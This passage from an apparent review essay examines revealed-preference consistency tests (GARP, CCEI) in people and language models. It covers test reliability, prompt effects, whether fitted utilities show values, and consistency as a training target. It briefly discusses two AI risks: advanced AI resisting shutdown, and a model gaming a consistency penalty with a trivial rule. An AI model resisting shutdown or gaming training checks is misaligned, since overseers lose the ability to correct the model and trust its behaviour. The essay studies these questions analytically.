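The overall figure of 47% does not show the large differences between the rules. People usually corrected violations of transitivity, the axiom in the table most closely related to GARP, but not violations of independence, which GARP does not require. In an online follow-up with 500 people, participants changed their lottery choices to fit independence in 31% of conflicts, and changed them to fit the opposite rule equally often. Many of those revisions may therefore have come from people agreeing with whichever rule was on the screen.

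Bayle, Dubois and Varaine (2026), in *Reconsidering mistakes*, reanalysed the original data because the pooled result had given extra weight to people with many conflicts and to rules with many questions. After correcting for this, they found that people revised their choices significantly more often for an axiom than for its opposite only with transitivity and IIA. In their new online experiment on IIA with 451 people, participants corrected an average of 21% of their violations of the axiom, compared with 7% for its opposite. This confirms the direction of the effect, but most violations remained. IIA was selected by 78% of participants and its opposite by 51%, so at least 29% selected two rules that contradict each other. Many people probably did not understand the rules or pay much attention to them.

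Nielsen and Rehbeck did not test GARP, though they suggest their method would work for the weak axiom. Budget tests give mixed evidence on whether revising choices reduces violations. Second graders who changed more of their snack choices on a second look ended up with fewer violations. Breig and Feldman (2020), in *Risky Mistakes and Revisions*, found that adults became more consistent when they could revise their decisions. But Nitsch, Lüpken and colleagues (2022), in *On the reliability of individual economic rationality measurements*, could not replicate that finding. They let 97 people revise 10 choices from each block of 40, and the mean CCEI fell slightly, by 0.025 in one block and 0.013 in the other.

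These participants saw their earlier choice again, but not the choices it conflicted with, so they could notice a slip of the mouse but hardly a contradiction between, say, the 7th and 31st budgets. Showing people the conflicting pairs from a budget test would better test whether they regard GARP violations as mistakes.

### How stable a person's score is

Many studies treat consistency as a personal trait that might depend on age, schooling or brain structure. If it is one, people should get similar scores when they take the test again. Nitsch and colleagues checked this in eight sets of data covering more than 1,600 people. They used the intraclass correlation, which can be written as

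reliability = variance between people / (variance between people + variance due to error).

A value of 1 means that all the differences in scores come from differences between people. The researchers adopted a standard under which values below 0.5 are poor, those from 0.5 to 0.75 are moderate, and those above 0.75 are good.

| Comparison | CCEI | Houtman–Maks index |
|---|---|---|
| Same giving task, twice in one session | 0.43–0.52 | 0.34–0.64 |
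| Same giving task, displayed as a graph, a slider or a list | 0.37–0.41 | 0.28–0.32 |
| Same giving task, five months apart | 0.51 | 0.53 |
| Two halves of the Berkeley experiment | 0.26 | 0.44 |
| Two halves of the Dutch survey | 0.50 | 0.16 |
| Two halves of the brain-scanning experiment | 0.18 | 0.69 |

The first two rows come from a study of 148 people, who made 40 choices each time they used a display. The reliability of the CCEI was no lower after five months than within a session, which suggests that part of the score is stable. Changing only the display reduced reliability to about 0.4, so part of a person's apparent consistency is specific to how the experimenter presents the budgets.

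Comparing two halves of a test understates the reliability of the whole, because each half has fewer choices. The standard correction for test length raises the Dutch figure from 0.50 to about 0.67, though it is only approximate for an index that depends on the worst conflict. That dependence also makes the index less stable. In *Influence of memory processes on choice-consistency*, the correlation between two tests was about zero for the CCEI and the money pump index, but 0.30 for the Houtman–Maks index and 0.35 for the minimum cost index, which are less sensitive to a single odd choice.

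Nitsch and colleagues blame the low reliability mainly on a lack of real differences between people, most of whom score highly. If people's true scores and the errors both have a standard deviation of 0.05, the formula gives a reliability of 0.5. In a more varied population, where true scores have a standard deviation of 0.10, the same test would have a reliability of 0.8. They also argue that measurement error is small, since one person's repeated CCEI scores typically varied by about 15% of their average. But that is not small compared with the differences researchers are trying to explain. For someone who averages 0.9, it is about 0.13, more than twice the difference between the youngest and oldest groups in the Dutch survey.

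The low figures do not refute findings about groups, because error tends to average out when researchers compare hundreds of older and younger people. Error also usually weakens a correlation rather than creating one, so it is a poor explanation for the link between consistency and wealth in the Netherlands. But a single test is a weak basis for calling an individual more or less rational, and small studies that correlate the CCEI with brain measurements are likely to give unreliable results. The low figures and the lack of correlation between people's consistency in experiments and in supermarkets suggest that any general trait of consistency is weak.

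Aguiar and Kashaev also cite the low reliability as a drawback of Andrews's proposal to train language models towards a higher CCEI. This objection is less convincing, because a trainer needs to know whether one model's choices have become more consistent, and the index can show this without distinguishing well between people who are nearly all consistent.

### Repeating the question without the noise

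Researchers can separate causes of violations in language models that are hard to separate in people. They can ask a model the same question a hundred times, starting a new conversation each time and setting the temperature to 0. Variation in the answers then measures the remaining noise, and changing only the wording measures the effect of presentation.

In the tests of GPT-3.5, presentation mattered far more than sampling noise. Its mean scores barely changed with the temperature but fell sharply when the prices were reworded or the options were listed. GPT-4 seems to have repeated the same small mistake across runs, whereas random errors would vary. An option's position on a menu also affected many models' choices between similar options. People seem less sensitive to presentation than GPT-3.5. Rewording the prices or listing the options hardly affected their average scores, although an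 individual's score can vary considerably between two sittings of the same test.

Presentation explains only part of the violations, because every round in a run used the same format. GPT-3.5 must also have responded unevenly to the numbers, perhaps by dividing the budget in proportion to the exchange rates at some prices and equally at others. The new wording made these uneven responses more common. Researchers could examine them by changing an exchange rate in tiny steps, such as from 0.80 to 0.81, and recording where the answer jumps. A jump at a temperature of 0 would point to an irregular rule, which averaging over repeated answers would not remove.

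### What counts as one agent

A revealed-preference test assumes that one agent made all the choices. A person's choices usually meet this assumption clearly. A language model's answers depend not only on its weights, the numbers it learned in training, but also on its instructions, the role it plays and the conversation so far. If a test treats every answer from the same weights as the choice of one agent, it can find contradictions between roles even when the choices within each role are consistent.

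Suppose a model has 8 to spend on crisps and juice. It always spends three quarters of this on crisps with one prompt and one quarter with another. Each habit alone satisfies GARP at any prices. But the model buys (3, 2) at prices (2, 1) with the first prompt and (2, 3) at prices (1, 2) with the second. These are the original shopper's two contradictory purchases, so the CCEI for the combined record is 0.875.

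Whether this counts against the model depends on how the prompts differ. If one tells it to shop for a child who loves crisps and the other for a child who loves juice, it should choose differently, as a parent would. If both describe the same shopper in different words, a difference in its choices is a fault. Andrews takes a similar view. He would test consistency only within a fixed role, but he would count contradictions that arise when the same formal problem is presented in different words or a different order.

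Violations that appear only between wordings are worth counting because anyone who deals with a model can choose the wording. A trader could exploit the model by buying from it with one description and selling to it with another, even if its choices are consistent within each wording.

Some rewordings aren't neutral. Calling one option the "default" may suggest that somebody recommends it, and a very awkward description tests reading comprehension more than preference. Researchers can check comprehension by asking the model what each option would pay, as Chen and colleagues did with GPT-3.5.

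A model that can see its earlier answers may continue their pattern. Starting a new conversation for each budget, so that the model can't see them, tests whether it has a stable tendency. Researchers could run both versions, since a model that is consistent only when it sees its earlier answers might contradict itself in the next conversation.

A fair comparison of models and people would give both the same rewordings. Chen and colleagues showed each price format to a separate group of people, so their experiment couldn't test whether a person's choices were consistent across formats. Nitsch and colleagues gave the same people three displays of one task but scored each display separately. Scoring each person's choices from all three displays together would show how often people fail the stricter test that Andrews proposes for models.

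He also suggests having a second model search for problems on which the first is likely to fail. This would be a good way to find faults before a model handles money. The resulting score could not be compared with a human CCEI from randomly drawn budgets, because nobody has searched in the same way for the wordings that most confuse people. A better test for comparisons would draw the rewordings at random from a fixed list and report two scores, one within each wording and one for all the choices together. The gap between them would measure how much presentation adds to the inconsistency.

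## What consistent choice does and does not show about goals

Afriat's theorem guarantees that an agent whose choices satisfy GARP acts as if it were maximizing a utility function. It does not imply that the agent calculates utilities or wants anything. For example, Aguiar and Kashaev created artificial shoppers to train their forecasting model. For each purchase, a program divides a budget of 100 at random among three goods. If the purchase would create a GARP violation with the earlier ones, the program discards it and draws again. Some utility function therefore rationalizes each finished record of 50 purchases, even though the program never calculated a utility and the "shopper" is only a list of numbers.

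### Why any behaviour can count as maximizing utility

GARP can reject a set of choices only because it limits what utility may depend on. The shopper who bought (2, 3) at prices (1, 2) and (3, 2) at prices (2, 1) fails the test because the same function has to rank the two bundles on both days. Suppose utility may also depend on the day. If c is the number of bags of crisps and j the number of boxes of juice, let

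u = cʷ j¹⁻ʷ, with w = ¼ on the first day and w = ¾ on the second.

An agent that maximizes this function spends a share w of its budget on crisps, which is 2 out of 8 on the first day and 6 out of 8 on the second, just as the shopper did. It still prefers more of either good on both days. The function could depend on the wording of the question, or on everything that has happened to the agent so far, instead of on the day. If the circumstances of every choice differ, each choice can have its own utility function, and no record of choices can fail the test.

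Moral philosophers use a similar method, called consequentializing, to restate theories about rules as theories about maximizing value. *Consequentializing and Its Consequences* gives the example of an absolute ban on lying, which becomes, roughly, a requirement that each agent treat her own lies as infinitely bad. The restated theory forbids the same lies, so calling someone who obeys it a maximizer adds nothing to saying that she follows a rule.

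When utility depends only on the bundle, by contrast, past choices limit future ones. Suppose a shopper has bought (4, 2) at prices (1, 2) and (2, 4) at prices (2, 1), spending 8 each time, and now has 6 to spend with both prices at 1. Both earlier bundles now cost exactly 6, so whatever the shopper buys is revealed preferred to each of them. GARP therefore excludes any bundle that would have cost less than 8 at either earlier set of prices. This leaves only the middle third of the budget line, from (2, 4) to (4, 2), and a random chooser would pick a bundle outside it two times out of three. In 1982 Varian showed how to make such predictions, but they require an agent that satisfies GARP exactly. If utility may also depend on the day, the shopper could buy any bundle on the line.

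A utility function that predicts well can still misdescribe what an agent cares about. Consider an agent that ranks bundles by the amount of juice and uses crisps only to break ties. It always spends everything on juice, so it satisfies GARP. No utility function represents its ranking of all possible bundles, but u = 100j + c fits every purchase as long as a box of juice costs less than 100 times as much as a bag of crisps. If juice became more expensive than that, an agent that maximized this function would switch to crisps, but the original agent would still buy only juice.

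### Do fitted utilities show that a model has values?

Mazeika and colleagues take the good fit of utility functions to the models' choices as evidence of "coherent, emergent value systems" that go beyond "simply parroting training biases". They contrast this view with earlier work, which often treated AI systems as having no values in any meaningful sense.

Ajayi and colleagues reply that philosophers often regard such representations as cheap. They cite Isaacs (2014), in *Duty and knowledge*, who, on their account, argues that one can always fit a utility function to a set of pairwise choices. (Lazar, one of the three co-authors, notes in *Duty And Doubt* that Isaacs himself does not endorse the 2014 paper.)

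The claim that a utility function can be fitted to any set of choices is too strong if the fit must be exact and the list of options is fixed. No utility function fits a preference for A over B, B over C and C over A. The claim becomes true if one may redescribe the options, for example by treating "A when offered with B" and "A when offered with C" as different things. It also holds in a weaker sense for the statistical model in *Utility Engineering*, which produces a utility for every event whatever the answers are. Given a cycle of three equally firm preferences, the model would assign all three events the same utility and predict the answers badly. Fitted utilities therefore provide evidence only through their accuracy, which could have been low.

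Ajayi and colleagues consider the real test to be whether a model's preferences generalize to new cases. They connect this with trust, because people have little basis for relying on an agent if they cannot tell from its choice in one situation what it will do in a related one.

The language models did fairly well on the paper's own test, which measured how well a statistical model fitted to most of the comparisons predicted the rest. Ajayi and colleagues paired each remaining trial in which the language model had picked the ladder's event with trials in which it had not. On average, the statistical model gave the higher probability to the trial with that pick in 91.8% of pairs, compared with 66.4% after the researchers shuffled the steps of the ladder. The shuffled figure stayed above 50% because some of the competing events are easier to beat, whatever the step. Ajayi and colleagues accept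 that the language models behave as if they had some kind of latent utility over the steps, even though many individual curves dip.

However, the remaining comparisons used the same ladders and the same other events as the fitted comparisons, so they were new cases only in a narrow sense. A model could also be predictable because it reproduces regular patterns in its training text, which is how Ajayi and colleagues interpret the results. The model could still have values, since people also acquire theirs from others. A more informative test would check whether the utilities fitted to a model's answers predict what it does in a task where the preferred outcome takes some effort to reach.

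A language model's decisions may not match its answers to questions. Andrews describes work by Yamin and co-authors (2026), who asked models for probabilities and also gave them decisions to make. The stated probabilities did not fully explain the decisions.

Andrews cites *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Tan and co-authors, 2025) as disputing whether rational-choice theory is an appropriate foundation for describing language models at all. One of its concerns is that a utility function cannot represent values that cannot be ranked against each other. Most consistency tests cannot show whether a model has such values, because they require it to choose. A model that cannot rank a human life against a work of art still has to reply A or B, and if it replies the same way each time, it passes.

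### The debate about advanced AI

Some writers on AI risk expect AI systems to become more consistent as they become more capable, regardless of how consistent current models are. Eliezer Yudkowsky argues that an agent that cannot lose money to money pumps or Dutch books behaves as if it had consistent probabilities and utilities and maximized expected utility. He expects a very capable agent to look like an expected-utility maximizer to people, because it should not waste resources in ways that people can spot.

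Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, objected in 2018 that this does not show that the agent pursues goals. If utility may depend on the whole history of the world, much as the shopper's utility depends on the day, then a robot that only twitches maximizes a utility function that ranks that exact series of twitches highest. Concluding that an advanced AI will gather resources or resist being switched off requires a further assumption about what it cares about.

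The philosopher Elliott Thornley argued in 2023 that the theorems people usually cite in this debate show that an agent whose preferences satisfy certain axioms can be represented as maximizing expected utility, but not that agents must maximize expected utility to avoid losses. One of these axioms, completeness, requires the agent to rank any two options or regard them as equally good.

Suppose an agent cannot rank a holiday against a painting, and adding $10 to the holiday does not help it decide. It might swap the holiday plus $10 for the painting, then swap the painting for the holiday alone, and end up $10 poorer. It can avoid this loss without completing its ranking by refusing any option that is worse than one it has already given up.

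*Absolutist AI* (Barrington, 2023) proposes building AI systems that do not maximize expected value. These systems would put duties, such as not killing, above every other consideration. They would round small expected violations down to zero, since otherwise the duty not to kill would forbid even driving to a supermarket.

Barrington uses an example to show that this conflicts with expected utility. Ronnie, who has a duty not to kill but no duty to save lives, points a revolver at Amber. One of its 100 chambers is loaded. If the loaded chamber is chamber 1, pulling the trigger would kill Amber but prevent many other deaths. If it is any other, pulling the trigger would only frighten her.

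Ronnie should not pull the trigger if he knows that chamber 1 is loaded, because of his duty, or if he knows that another chamber is loaded, because he would frighten Amber for nothing. But he doesn't know which is loaded, and if a 1% risk of killing rounds to zero, he should pull it, because the chance of saving many lives outweighs the fright. An expected-utility maximizer who would refuse in both cases must also refuse when unsure which case applies. Barrington argues that systems that choose as Ronnie should would not be irrational, and that their environment would not push them towards maximizing expected value.

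Experiments can test only some of these claims. Shah's example of the twitching robot and Thornley's point about the theorems are matters of logic. Yudkowsky's prediction is partly empirical, and consistency tests help assess it because they limit utility to things like money, food or lives. By this measure, current models do not yet fit the prediction. Large models were close to perfectly consistent when dividing points between two goods, but some models set selling prices below their buying prices, which anyone could exploit.

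Training experiments can test whether pressure to perform well makes a model more coherent. Andrews reports that Chandak and co-authors (2025) rewarded a language model for accurate forecasts, and its probabilities became less open to arbitrage even though the training did not target consistency. This supports Yudkowsky's argument as it applies to beliefs. It is weaker evidence about preferences, because accurate probabilities are bound to be nearly coherent, while preferences have no similar standard of accuracy.

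Researchers looking for incomplete preferences would have to let the agent decline to choose. They could give it the holiday and offer to swap it for the painting, then do the reverse, and repeat both offers with $10 added. An agent that refuses every swap may have no ranking of the two options. It may instead be attached to whatever it already has, so the experiment would need a separate check for that.

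Passing a consistency test is weak evidence that an agent has goals, because worms' average choices and many one-line rules also pass GARP. Evidence of a goal would include an agent changing its methods when something blocks it and working towards the same outcome in different settings, but consistency tests do not measure either.

### From GARP to expected utility

The debate about advanced AI concerns expected utility, which requires much more than GARP. Dembo and colleagues measured the difference for the 154 people who divided money among three assets. Participants knew that exactly one asset would pay out and that asset 2 had a one-in-three chance, but not how the remaining two-thirds probability was split between assets 1 and 3.

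Suppose someone made these two purchases:

| Prices of assets 1, 2 and 3 | Amounts bought | Cost | Cost of the other purchase |
|---|---|---|---|
| (2, 3, 6) | (2, 3, 1) | 19 | 23 |
| (6, 3, 2) | (1, 3, 2) | 19 | 23 |

The person could not have afforded either purchase on the other occasion, so the two choices satisfy GARP. But the first purchase contains more of asset 2 than of asset 1, even though asset 1 was cheaper. If asset 1 were at least as likely to pay out as asset 2, the person could have swapped the two amounts and spent only 18 without being worse off. The purchase therefore makes sense only if asset 1 has less than a one-in-three chance of paying out. By the same reasoning, the second purchase makes sense only if asset 3 has less than a one-in-three chance. These conditions cannot both hold, because the chances of assets 1 and 3 add up to two-thirds.

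This is a version of a paradox that Daniel Ellsberg described in 1961. People who dislike unknown probabilities behave as if whichever uncertain asset they hold more of were the less likely one to pay. A simple model of such ambiguity aversion is

U = ⅔α u(lower) + ⅓ u(x₂) + ⅔(1 − α) u(higher),

where x₂ is the amount of asset 2, and "lower" and "higher" are the smaller and larger of the amounts of assets 1 and 3. At α = ½ this is expected utility with equal probabilities. A larger α gives more weight to the worse of the two uncertain payoffs, and α = 0.7 can explain both purchases in the table.

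Dembo and colleagues calculated a separate CCEI for each standard. The ranges for GARP below follow from the percentiles they report.

| Share of participants scoring above | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.95 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GARP | 90–95% | 75–90% | 50–75% |
| Broad class of ambiguity models | 83% | 68% | 38% |
| Equal probabilities, but not necessarily expected utility | 66% | 45% | 22% |
| The ambiguity model above | 71% | 40% | 16% |
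| Expected utility with equal probabilities | 54% | 29% | 14% |

(The broad class includes any utility function that treats assets 1 and 3 alike and never favours a bundle that is clearly worse given the known probabilities.)

Between about 115 and 139 people scored above 0.9 on GARP, but only 44 did so for expected utility, so roughly a third of the people who came that close to GARP came equally close to expected utility. Seventy-seven people scored above 0.9 on at least one of the two intermediate models, equal probabilities and the ambiguity model.

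One participant almost always bought nearly equal amounts of the two uncertain assets, so the payoff was nearly the same whichever of them paid out. These choices were orderly and easy to describe, but far from expected utility. The participant scored 0.660 on expected utility, compared with 0.943 on GARP and 0.852 on the ambiguity model.

A more flexible model always fits at least as well, so Dembo and colleagues also simulated choosers who treated the three assets alike but made random errors. Allowing for ambiguity raised the real participants' scores more than those of simulated choosers with similar starting scores, so some of the improvement probably reflects a real dislike of unknown probabilities.

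Participants also fell short of maximizing expected utility when they knew the probabilities. In this otherwise identical experiment, the 168 participants' expected-utility scores were statistically indistinguishable from those of the 154 who faced unknown probabilities. Most of the 168 participants' shortfall came from contradictory choices or from buying more of an asset that cost more and was no more likely to pay out.

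In *GARP-EFM*, Aguiar and Kashaev report a mean CCEI of 0.870. For the same people, Dembo and colleagues report a median of 0.964 in *Ever since Ellsberg*, and their percentiles imply a mean of at least about 0.92. Unless the two teams calculated the index differently, one of these results is wrong.

With three assets, researchers can also distinguish direct contradictions between two choices from longer cycles. All 134 people who violated GARP contradicted themselves directly at least once, and only 25 also had cycles that contained no direct contradiction. Dembo and colleagues interpret the direct contradictions as a sign of incomplete preferences, because an agent that always picked its favourite according to a complete ranking would avoid them, even if the ranking contained cycles. But a slip of the mouse can also produce a direct contradiction, so the result is not good evidence that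 people have the kind of incomplete preferences Thornley describes.

### Consistency as a training target

Andrews proposes using these tests to train language models as well as to evaluate them. A program would generate artificial choice problems, collect the model's answers and calculate a penalty for inconsistency. Training would then adjust the model to reduce the penalty along with its other errors. Nobody would have to label the right answers, because the test compares the model's answers only with one another.

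He describes three penalties. The penalty for probabilities is the largest profit a bettor could guarantee per unit staked, which is 0.05 for the model that put the chances of rain and no rain at 60% and 50%. The penalty for budgets is 1 − CCEI.

The penalty for violating expected utility is similar to the CCEI, but it works on payoffs. Whether choices fit expected utility depends on which payoffs the agent made larger than others, and at what prices. Andrews counts one payoff as larger than another only if it is still larger after being multiplied by a number e, and lowers e from 1 until the contradictions disappear. The penalty is 1 − e at that point.

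The agent that bought 3 rain claims and 2 dry claims, and later 20 rain claims and 30 dry claims, satisfied GARP but not expected utility. Its budget penalty is therefore 0. Its choices become consistent with expected utility only when e falls to ⅔, where 3 no longer counts as larger than 2, or 30 as larger than 20, so its expected-utility penalty is 1 − ⅔ = ⅓.

A trainer would have to decide whether that second penalty is desirable. Andrews points out that expected utility rules out ambiguity aversion, which some people may want in a system that faces real uncertainty. Expected utility also usually assumes that money is equally valuable in all circumstances, although someone may need it more in a flood. Weaker standards allow both ambiguity aversion and a value of money that depends on circumstances.

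Andrews's main warning is that a model could satisfy every axiom and still have terrible beliefs and aims. For example, a model that divides a hospital's budget between treatment and advertising would have a budget penalty of zero if it always spent everything on advertising. Training that made a model with bad aims more consistent, without changing those aims, might even make it better at achieving them. Andrews therefore presents the penalties as an addition to human feedback and other training signals. He suggests that once a model passes the consistency tests, researchers could examine which utility functions fit its choices and whether those aims are acceptable.

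A model could also reduce the penalty by following a simple rule, such as spending half of every budget on each good, and ignoring what its user needs. Andrews would vary the problems and their wording, but a model following this rule would pass however the problems were worded. Trainers would have to check that the model's choices still change when the user's preferences do.

Aguiar and Kashaev object that the proposed penalty may disrupt training in unexpected ways, and that someone has to decide how heavily to weight it. They put the economic theory into the training data instead. They fine-tuned Chronos-2 on 40,000 of their artificial shoppers and used another 10,000 to check its progress, adjusting only 1–2% as many parameters as full retraining would. They then gave the model 35 choices by each of the 154 real participants and had it predict up to 15 more. They regard this approach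 and Andrews's as complementary.

At a horizon of ten choices, the fine-tuned model predicted better than the original for 121 people and worse for 33. It was somewhat more accurate for people with higher CCEIs (a correlation of 0.46), but it also predicted better than the original for many people who violated GARP.

These results do not show that consistency caused the improvement. Every artificial shopper spent exactly 100, as the real participants did, so the model may have learned mainly that spending has to add up to the budget. Aguiar and Kashaev compared their model with the original Chronos-2 and with random purchases, but did not train a version on shoppers who spend the whole budget and violate GARP. That comparison would show how much of the gain came from consistency. They also suggest checking whether the model's predictions satisfy GARP, but do not report doing so. If the predictions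 passed, they would describe consistent shoppers, but this would not show that the model has preferences of its own.
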